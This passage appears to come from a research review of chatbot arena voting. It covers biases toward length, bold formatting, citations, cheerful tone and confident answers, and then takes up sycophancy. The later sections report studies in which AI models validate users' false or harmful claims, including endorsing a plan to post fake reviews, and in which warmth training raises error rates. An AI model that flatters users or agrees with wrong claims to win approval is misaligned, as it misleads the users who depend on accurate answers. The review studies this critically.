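Scale AI's regression does adjust for the model, and it still showed that users favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers. The technical report gives no coefficients, but it shows how each adjustment changed the rankings. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th out of 13 models. Adjusting for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3, which often sent plain text, from 9th to 5th.

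The programmer Liu (2026) analysed a public set of 140,000 Arena text battles, of which about 98,000 were usable, and tried to predict the winner from 11 features of style and tone, without using the meaning of the answers or the names of the models. Given one battle that the left-hand answer won and one that it lost, you could use these features to tell which was which 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Word count was by far the strongest predictor, followed by bold text and paragraph structure, while bullet points counted slightly against an answer.

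Without model names in the analysis, Liu couldn't tell whether longer answers win votes or stronger models write longer answers. Liu therefore looked separately at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. In these battles, style predicted the winner 58.5% of the time, and the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the apparent effect of length had come from battles between unequal models. Paragraphs and bullet points were more useful predictors in the close battles.

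A score of 58.5% means that style decides some close battles but leaves most of the outcome unexplained, so Liu's conclusion that the top of the leaderboard had become "a beauty pageant" goes too far. The models' overall win rates scored even lower, at 53%, but that was almost guaranteed because the battles were selected to pair models with similar win rates. The lower score is therefore little evidence of how much the content of the particular answers mattered.

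### Do citations win votes?

Search models add links to their sources, and voters prefer answers with more of them. In the votes that Miroyan and colleagues studied, the coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so one standard deviation more citations went with 23% better odds of winning, or a 36-point advantage. First and third place on that leaderboard were 21 points apart. However, longer answers have room for more citations, and the researchers appear to have estimated the effects of length and citations separately, so part of the 36 points may be due to length.

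More citations would be a good reason to prefer an answer if the sources backed it up. To test this, the researchers had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page cited for it. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Because irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones, voters seem to have rewarded the presence of a link without following it.

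Researchers voting on answers in their own field were more discerning about citations. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes on answers to questions about scientific literature. The number of citations had little effect on votes, with a coefficient of 0.039. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155 and irrelevant or contradicting ones had −0.154, so a bad citation hurt an answer's chances about as much as a good one helped.

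Expertise could explain the difference, since a chemist may recognise that a cited paper is about something else, but the sites also differ in other ways. SciArena gives both models the same 30 extracts from papers, and its voters came to judge how well the models used the literature. An ordinary user checking the news has less reason to open the links.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

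All of these estimates come from answers that differed in content as well as style. LMSYS planned randomised trials in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending them in September 2026. A few experiments come close to such trials.

Miroyan and colleagues randomised whether their site showed citations in the style of the company that made the model or in a standard style. The choice had no significant effect on votes or rankings. Because it was randomised, this is good evidence about citation style, but we can't infer from it what would happen if the site removed the links or bold formatting from an answer.

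*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the length of an answer affects practising lawyers' preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers usually preferred the better answer, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers then rewrote the weaker answers to reverse the difference in length. If the better answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target for the rewrite would be 1,300.

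Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs. They chose the better answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original comparisons. The drop is clear, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 11 to 41 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues used a simple model to divide up the original advantage. If quality adds Q percentage points to an even chance and length adds L, then:

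before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length would account for about two thirds of the better answer's original advantage, and if both answers had been the same length, the better one would have won 57% of the time.

That calculation assumes that the rewriting changed only the length. That can't be quite true, because the extra 600 words also added content. Some of it may have been useful legal analysis, so the lawyers might have had good reason to change their minds. Still, the experiment shows that experts can come to prefer an answer meant to be worse once it is long enough, which makes it less likely that the preference for length comes only from inexperience.

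Yang and colleagues also noticed that the size of the length difference mattered little in the original comparisons. The lawyers picked the better answer 64% of the time when the difference was smallest and 66% when it was largest. They may have noticed only which answer was longer.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of formatting used a language model as the judge. In two examples in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but switched to A when it had bold type or lists. Two examples chosen to illustrate a problem can't show how common it is, and a model's preferences may not match a person's. Still, adding formatting to an answer and checking whether the preference changes is the right test, and an arena could easily run it with its own visitors.

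### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the main regression results side by side as odds changes per standard deviation.

| Source | Arena | Length | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Arena, text | +28% | +2% | +3% |
| Chou and colleagues | Arena, images | +31% | +5% | −2% |
| Miroyan and colleagues | Arena, search | +40% | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | SciArena | +15% | – | – |
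| Zilinskas and colleagues | Compar:IA | +8% | +11% | +2% |

Longer answers did better in every study. Lists made almost no difference once the regression controlled for length, which is consistent with Liu's slightly negative result for bullet points. Bold text had a positive coefficient in every study that measured it.

The studies disagree most clearly on whether length or bold text matters more. Length mattered much more on Arena in 2024, while bold mattered slightly more on Compar:IA in 2026. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against comparing their Compar:IA coefficients with LMSYS's, because LMSYS used relative differences in style and they used plain differences.

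This could explain much of the gap in the length effect. If voters notice proportional differences in length, a regression on absolute differences will average a large effect between short answers with a small one between long answers. The Compar:IA results, 44.6% for short answers and 6.3% for long ones, are consistent with this. The Compar:IA regression also includes language measures, which account for some of the effect that LMSYS attributed to length.

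LMSYS's method could instead underestimate the effect of bold. When one answer has no bold, LMSYS's ratio is the same whether the other has one bold phrase or thirty, so the estimate will be too low if voters ignore a single bold phrase but like many. Plain counts would measure that effect better.

Liu's analysis suggests that the method is not the only reason. It seems to have used plain differences on Arena votes, and word count still came out well ahead of bold. But Liu didn't adjust for which models were competing, and that lead mostly disappeared in battles between similar models, where the results look more like Compar:IA's. The sites also differ in language, audience and date, any of which could matter.

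SciArena's low length coefficient may mean that researchers are less biased towards long answers, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but it may also be low because the site's answers vary less in length. SciArena tells every model to write plain text from the same sources, and a second model tidies up the result. The coefficient measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in length. If SciArena's process makes answers more similar in length, that difference is smaller, and the coefficient will be lower even if its voters care about length as much as anyone else.

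Arena and Compar:IA both release their votes and the text of the answers. Applying both formulas to both sets of votes, with the same style features and an adjustment for the models, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the formulas and how much from the voters.

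## Do voters reward a confident or cheerful tone?

Cheerful answers do slightly better than neutral ones on Arena, but tone matters far less than length. The first evidence came from the April 2025 test in which LMArena added tone and emoji to style control. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, labelled the tone of each answer, from very negative (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive) to very positive (excited and highly encouraging). LMArena told it to judge only the chatbot's manner and ignore the user's messages and the subject matter.

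| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Length | 0.2381 | – |

The coefficient for length is about eight times the one for a very positive tone, and the one for emoji is almost zero.

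Every answer has exactly one tone label, so only the gaps between the tone coefficients matter. The gap between very positive and neutral is 0.054 with all the features included and 0.088 with only tone and emoji. When length and formatting are left out, the tone coefficients include part of their effects, just as the list coefficients included part of the effect of length. LMArena stressed that a positive tone keeps a strong effect "even without formatting", but leaving out those features makes this a weaker test of tone.

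The win rates suggest a much larger effect than the regression does. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 98 points, while the regression's gap of 0.054 corresponds to only 9 points if read as plain log-odds. The true figure is higher if LMArena divided the tone labels by their standard deviations, as style control does for other features, but it is probably still far below 98.

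Most of the difference presumably comes from other features that cheerful answers share. LMArena's example of a very positive answer uses more than 200 words, emoji and a bulleted list to say which actor owned a certain dog. Some models also write this way much more than others. When LMArena controlled for tone as well as style, Grok 3 fell in the rankings, and so did an experimental Llama 4 model, which Meta had customised for human preference according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued tone, rose.

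### What the tone labels pick up

The examples LMArena published suggest that the labels capture more than tone. In the "very negative" example, the user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The model replies that this never happened and is impossible, and that the question is nonsense. The reply is blunt but correct, and any answer that gave a date would have been wrong, however friendly.

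In the "negative" example, the model tells the user that part of a puzzle was unnecessary and then gets the puzzle wrong. Sally has three brothers, each of whom has two sisters, and the model concludes that Sally has seven sisters instead of one. The "neutral" example is a failed attempt at a sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last. Voters might have rejected either answer for its mistakes rather than its tone. A handful of examples can't show how common this is, but they are a reason to doubt that the coefficients measure only a taste for cheerfulness.

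It might also help explain the odd result that very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. LMArena suggested that some users ask to be insulted, with prompts like "Roast me", and vote for the model that complies. Corrections of false premises could have the same effect. In both cases the harsh answer would win because it suits the prompt, which a single coefficient for tone can't capture.

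### Later estimates from Arena votes

Two later studies used different labels. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed English-language votes from two Arena data releases, covering the summer of 2024 and April to July 2025. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 battles from the same two releases. Both studies adjusted for which model wrote the answer, its length and its formatting, and treated votes that both answers were equally bad as a separate choice. Fradkin and colleagues also had a language model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, to compare answers that were about equally correct.

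The table shows how each feature changes an answer's odds of winning for a voter with average tastes, compared with a neutral answer or, for emoji, an answer without any.

| Feature | Caoui | Fradkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | +6% | +4% |
| Negative tone | −29% | +1% |
| Assertive | −4% | −5% |
| Tentative | −19% | −10% |
| Any emoji | +10% | +11% |

In both studies, a positive tone helps a little. A 4% increase in the odds means winning 51% of battles against an equal opponent, or a 7-point rating advantage. By comparison, in Fradkin and colleagues' results, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time, and an answer that scores 7 for accuracy beats one that scores 3 about 73% of the time. For coding prompts, Caoui found that a positive tone made no difference or hurt slightly.

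The two estimates for negative tone disagree completely, even though they come from much the same votes. Neither is good evidence of how voters react to a harsh answer. Both rest on few battles, since only about 2% of answers had a negative tone. Caoui's estimate was also close to zero in two simpler versions of the analysis and became large only when Caoui let tastes vary with the prompt.

Some evidence also counts against a general taste for warmth. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measured how human-like the language was in several collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. The preferred answers were slightly less human-like, by 4% in one collection, and this held within every topic except greetings. An answer can be upbeat without sounding like a person, so this doesn't contradict the Arena results, but it suggests that people don't simply want a chatbot to talk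 like a friend.

### Emoji

Emoji seem to help only slightly on average, because the users who dislike them nearly cancel out those who like them. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 46% of users dislike emoji.

The 11% effect in the table compares an answer that has emoji with one that has none. Only 11% of answers had any emoji, so in most battles the two answers didn't differ in this way. If one answer's use of emoji is unrelated to the other's, the effect is between 4% and 5% per standard deviation, close to the 3.3% that Zilinskas and colleagues found on Compar:IA.

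LMArena's estimate of nearly zero is the outlier. It was based on the number of emoji, and twenty in one answer may annoy people who would have liked a single emoji. The votes also came from an earlier period, when emoji were rarer. According to Caoui, the share of Arena answers containing emoji rose from 2% in the summer of 2024 to 15% in April to July 2025. The rarity of emoji in the earlier votes would have kept the coefficient small, as similar answer lengths may have done on SciArena.

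### Confidence and hedging

Caoui labelled confidence separately from tone, because an answer can be certain or doubtful whether it sounds cheerful or flat. Assertive answers give firm directions, such as "You should do X", while tentative ones use phrases like "This might help" or "I don't know".

Earlier research gave good reasons to expect voters to reward confidence. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models answer either with authority or with caution. Paid raters then looked for errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought that the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when the researchers' own check found fewer. (The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so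 they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

In the same study, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. This doesn't show that sounding confident raised the quality ratings, because good answers may come across as more assertive.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that the people who rate answers for AI training are biased against expressions of uncertainty. They also ran a small experiment in which 25 people saw hard questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of a chatbot's answer, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The participants relied on confident openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, but they relied on plain ones such as "The answer is" about as often. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

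Arena votes show a similar pattern. Tentative answers had 10% to 19% lower odds of winning than neutral ones, a disadvantage of 17 to 37 points. Assertive answers also did slightly worse than neutral ones, so there is no sign that voters reward an assertive tone. Caoui found that a tentative tone tended to reduce an answer's chances in every kind of task. Still, if users' tastes follow the bell curve that Fradkin and colleagues assume, their estimates imply that a bit over a third of users prefer tentative answers.

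However, direct evidence from arena votes is limited to two observational studies of much the same votes, and both used language models to identify which answers sounded tentative. Hedged answers could also have lost votes partly for other reasons.

Models may hedge more when they are likely to be wrong, which would explain why the penalty is about half as large in the study that adjusted for accuracy. But the two studies also differ in other ways, and the adjustment is imperfect. When Fradkin and colleagues grouped the accuracy scores into low, middle and high, a second language model agreed with the first on about 81% of answers.

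Models also hedge more when they disagree with the user, wholly or partly, than when they agree, as *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found in replies to posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. Some voters may therefore have been rejecting the disagreement rather than the hedging.

Both studies estimate a single average effect for justified and unjustified hedging, so they don't show whether voters punish hedging when it is justified. If a model tells a tenant the right notice period, adding "I'm not sure about this" makes the answer less useful, but if the period is wrong, the same words might stop the tenant from making an expensive mistake.

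Hedging can help people even as it lowers their opinion of an answer. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a model hedged its search answers in the first person. The hedges made people's own final answers more accurate, but made people less confident in the model's answers and less willing to act on them. Arena votes would reflect at most the loss of confidence, because nobody checks what voters go on to do.

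Expressing uncertainty doesn't always reduce trust. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw information about a model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Average confidence in the model's answers ranged from 3.44 to 3.62 out of 5, with no significant difference between the groups, including the baseline group at 3.58. Participants didn't vote between two answers, and a display of uncertainty may not have the same effect as a hesitant sentence. Still, developers may be able to express doubt in ways that put people off less than "I'm not sure, but maybe".

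Models have been moving towards the style that wins. Caoui reports that between the two periods the share of positive answers on Arena rose from 12% to 18% and the share of assertive ones from 42% to 48%, while tentative ones fell from 16% to 14%. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, which found that models prioritise decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Training on human preferences could have caused these changes, but the mix of prompts also changed, and better models have less reason to give tentative answers. The rise in assertive answers is harder to attribute to Arena's voters, who seem to like them slightly less than neutral ones.

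### What warmth does to accuracy

Training a model to be friendlier may make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with the original model.

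The questions covered trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more mistakes on all four:

| Test | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

After adjusting for the model and the test, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, a large change given that the original models had error rates of 4% to 35%. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, partly because the warm models were more likely to agree.

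Any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

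This is good evidence that this kind of training causes errors, but "warmth" included more than a friendly tone. In an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers printed the instructions they gave GPT-4o for rewriting replies. They asked for empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and a tone like that of the user's "closest and most supportive friend". A model trained on such replies might learn to validate the user's claims as well. Including examples of friendly disagreement might prevent some of the errors, which Ibrahim and colleagues suggest but did not test.

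The experiment involved no voting, but estimates from Fradkin and colleagues give a rough idea of what would happen in an arena. In their results, a positive tone raises the log-odds of winning by 0.04, while dropping from a perfect accuracy score to 3 out of 10 lowers them by about 1.3. If training for warmth caused that drop in 7.43% of answers, the average reduction would be 0.0743 × 1.3, or about 0.10, more than twice the gain from a positive tone. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since many arena prompts have no single correct answer, and the training changed much more than whether the tone was positive. But a developer who made a model warmer in this way could easily lose more votes through errors than the friendlier tone won.

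## Do voters reward flattery?

The more agreeable of two answers tends to win on Arena. This doesn't by itself show that voters like flattery, because users are often right, and a good answer will then agree with them.

Agreeing with a user is sycophantic only when the user is wrong. If a tenant writes that the landlord must give notice before coming in, and that is the law, the best answer confirms it. If the tenant writes that a spoken promise lets them move out tomorrow without paying, and it doesn't, an answer that agrees is sycophantic and could cost them a month's rent. Similarly, telling someone their essay is excellent is a fault only if the essay isn't excellent.

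To measure sycophancy, researchers have to judge the user's claim as well as the chatbot's answer, because a record of votes doesn't show who was right.

### The original evidence

For years the main evidence that people reward sycophancy came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic had collected to train its models. Paid workers had marked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views, and a regression estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred. The method resembles style control, but uses a language model's judgements instead of counts.

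Answers that matched the user's views did better than otherwise similar ones, and such agreement was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. An increase from 50% to 56% would equal about 42 points on Arena's scale, roughly the effect LMSYS found for a one-standard-deviation increase in length.

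Truthful answers also did better, so the workers seem to have liked both truth and agreement. But an answer can't offer both when the user is wrong. The regression didn't separate out those cases, so it couldn't show whether the workers still rewarded agreement in them.

Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between an answer that convincingly supported the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the explanation, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. The test was hard for the workers because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts and didn't let them look anything up.

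In the same study, the preference model used to train Claude 2, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, scored the sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Chatbots will therefore probably win more votes if they explain their corrections.

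Corrections could be less welcome to arena voters than to the crowd workers, because the mistake is often the voter's own rather than somebody else's.

### What Arena voters chose

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues studied Arena's votes directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model find the claims in users' messages and give each one a label such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. The same model scored every answer from 0, for a strong challenge to the user, to 6, for explicit validation. The researchers then checked whether the preferred answer had the higher score.

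They did this for 12,759 Arena comparisons in which the user had made at least one claim. They also did it for the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used and for Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in five countries chose among four answers. The last column in the table is calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (points) | Win rate of the more agreeable answer, ties left out |
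|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

In just over half of the Arena comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable, so agreeableness can't have decided the vote. In the rest, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 63 rating points. Like the raw win rates for cheerful answers, that figure doesn't account for length or for which model wrote the answer, and adjusting for them might shrink it a great deal.

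The margins depend on what the user had claimed:

| User's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

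The +14.2 for valid factual claims is reassuring, since voters should prefer an answer that accepts a true statement, but the +23.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal claims is not. This second category covers one-sided accounts of other people and bad judgements about how to treat them. In one of the researchers' examples, a landlord ignored black mould for six months, and the user now plans to ruin the landlord's ratings from several fake accounts. The sycophantic reply says that other tenants deserve to know, while the better one challenges the plan.

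Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That describes the Anthropic data well, but it is a generous reading of Arena, where the largest margin in the table is for claims that deserved a challenge. On the other hand, that margin may rest on few votes. The researchers report any category with more than 100 comparisons, and at 100 the 95% interval would be about 14 points either way. Only 18% of the Arena examples involved moral or interpersonal matters at all, while 86% involved facts. (An example could count as both.)

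How users presented a claim also mattered. When Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the margin was −3.5, meaning they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. When they made a valid claim and seemed to want confirmation, the margin was +21.8. Users appear to vote according to whether they wanted their claim checked or supported.

### Why agreeing is the safer bet

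The researchers also used a stricter measure, which counts only failures to challenge a claim that needed challenging. In 10.9% of the Arena comparisons, only the preferred answer had this fault, and in 8.8% only the other answer did. The difference is only about 2 points mainly because the two answers received the same verdict 80% of the time. When only one answer was at fault, it won 55% of the time.

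Voters were much harder on the opposite mistake of strongly challenging a valid claim. Only the losing answer did this in 6.3% of comparisons, and only the winning answer did in 2.2%, so the answer that made the mistake lost 74% of these comparisons.

On average, agreeing with the user wins more votes whether the user is right or wrong, which gives developers an uncomfortable incentive to make a model agree when it can't tell. An answer that goes along with a wrong claim beats one that doesn't 55% of the time, and an answer that accepts a correct claim beats one that wrongly attacks it 74% of the time. These figures are raw, however, and better models may simply make fewer unwarranted challenges.

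A model can still rank high without flattering users. In another part of the study, the researchers wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a chatbot to endorse a false, harmful or distorted claim. Claude Opus 4.6 endorsed the claim in about 0.2% of cases and was seventh in Arena's text ranking in November 2026, though it might have gained votes by being more agreeable. Sycophancy evidently doesn't prevent a high rank either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed the claim in 48% of cases and came first in SEAL Showdown's 2025 ranking before style adjustments.

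### How far to trust the grades

These findings depend on a language model's judgement of who was right and which answer was more agreeable. The grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of 398 test examples, but those verdicts came from the researchers and other experts they had recruited, and the test didn't cover Arena's votes in particular. Graders often disagreed on the real preference data. The main grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed on which answer was more validating, or that the two tied, for only 54% of pairs.

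Even so, Arena's overall margin was +10.2 with Claude as the grader and +9.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, close to the original +8.6. Random grading errors would tend to hide a preference rather than create one. The margins for particular kinds of claim are less reliable because they depend on how the grader judges the claim as well as the answers.

The researchers did the work at Meta, whose Muse Wonder model was fourth in Arena's November ranking. Three of them also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the least sign of sycophancy, and the paper recommends collecting preferences in a similar way. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, and the code is public, but researchers without a stake in any of the three datasets should repeat the analysis.

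### What the raters were asked to do

The people in the three datasets judged answers under different conditions. Arena's voters judge answers to their own messages, without instructions on what to look for. Anthropic told its workers to choose the more helpful answer, as if the request were their own. Community Alignment recruited people to express a range of values, which may have encouraged them to think about what a chatbot ought to say as well as which answer they enjoyed.

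The effect of higher stakes fits this explanation particularly well. On Arena, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 points when the user had little at stake to 16.3 when they had a lot. In the Anthropic data, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. A paid worker imagining a family quarrel may well want the chatbot to be careful, while somebody in the middle of one wants it to take their side.

Besides their instructions, the datasets also differed in their raters and messages. Arena had the largest share of users who seemed closed to criticism. About 37% of Community Alignment's messages were about how people see themselves, compared with about 10% of Arena's. Language doesn't explain the gap, because Community Alignment's margin was only +0.7 among its English examples.

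Community Alignment's raters are also susceptible to flattery. Among those in the United States, the margin for *invalid* factual claims was +10.1, based on 375 comparisons. To find out how much the instructions matter, researchers would have to show similar people the same pairs of answers and change only what each group is asked to judge. An arena could do this by asking some visitors which answer they prefer and others which one gives better advice.

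### What people choose when they can compare

Arena voters choose between whatever answers two models happened to write. In two experiments from 2026, researchers instead set the amount of flattery themselves, and the results seem to contradict each other.

The first, from May, is by the team behind the warmth-training experiment and several new colleagues. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each participant sent three messages to each of three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C. One supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one questioned them. All three ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone and formatting.

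The participants then chose the chatbot they most wanted to keep talking to, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. The reported test statistic implies that the other two received about 25% and 20%.

Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Earlier in the research, people had said they valued emotional support and validation more from friends and family than from AI, but their choices didn't follow that distinction as strictly. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that what people say they want from AI may differ from what they prefer once they use it.

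Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no demand for extra flattery. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30 used in economics, such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and for most decisions they then chatted with an AI before choosing. The AI had an ordinary prompt, and in some chats it also had instructions to help participants feel confident about the way they were leaning.

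After each chat, participants rated it and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again or a different one, knowing that one of these choices might count. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness on a five-point scale and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again (the average was 65%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The underlying model mattered more, with GPT-5.2 ahead of the older GPT-4o by 5.6 points.

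### Do the designs explain the difference?

The two experiments used different baselines. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. Because GPT-4o tends to validate users even without being told to, they ran each neutral answer through the model again to remove any approving language. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, with a more sycophantic version. Of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the way the user was already leaning, and extra instructions increased this to 77%.

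Both results make sense if people like some validation but tire of more. Adding plenty of validation to a model that gives none would then win many users over, but adding more to the usual amount would gain nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have settled near the level users like best. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but none was as one-sided as the extra-sycophantic version, and one-sidedness did not trend upward after 2024.

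The subject matter also differed. Someone describing a quarrel with a sister may want sympathy, and there is often no answer to check, while someone choosing an investment with real money at stake wants to get it right. In the economic tasks, the extra flattery also displaced information, so the more sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer facts and, when there was a correct answer, gave it less often. Participants may have rated it lower for that reason and not for the flattery itself.

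The experiments also measured demand differently. One had participants choose among three chatbots after trying them all, which made differences in manner obvious. Another had them ask for "the same" or "a different" chatbot after a single chat, so they had to guess what the different one would be like. This less sensitive test could have hidden a mild preference, although it doesn't explain why the usefulness ratings fell.

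Arena falls somewhere between the two experiments. Its voters see both answers side by side, as in the first, but they compare commercial models, which all tend to side with the user already. The second experiment is therefore a better guide to whether a developer could rise in the ranking by adding more flattery. The first may still be closer for personal and moral questions, where Arena's voters seemed most willing to reward unwarranted agreement. Repeating the three-way choice with an unaltered chatbot as a fourth option would help show which experiment better reflects Arena.

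### Do votes make models flatter?

Even if voters reward some flattery, models may have learned it elsewhere. Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In instruction tuning, it imitates examples of good answers. In preference training, it learns to produce the kind of answer that people, or programs standing in for them, prefer.

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on preference training, the last stage of training, which is commonly done with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some forms of sycophancy grow stronger after this stage, but that earlier work often left unclear whether the preferences or the training method was responsible. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but that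 the model was already sycophantic before that stage began.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) tested this at each stage of training, using three small models whose developers had released a copy from every stage. The table shows the sycophancy score in per cent just before and just after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
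| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average change was 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. The scores for advice, for example, rose by 27 to 35 points between the end of pre-training and the end of instruction tuning.

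One of the biggest later increases was in OLMo 3, whose rate of siding with the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in a final training stage. That stage rewarded answers a program could verify as correct, not answers that pleased people.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. In the preference data, the chosen answers activated it more than the rejected ones for all three models, so preferences did push towards sycophancy. But the instruction-tuning data activated it about as strongly on average, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction-tuning examples as preference examples.

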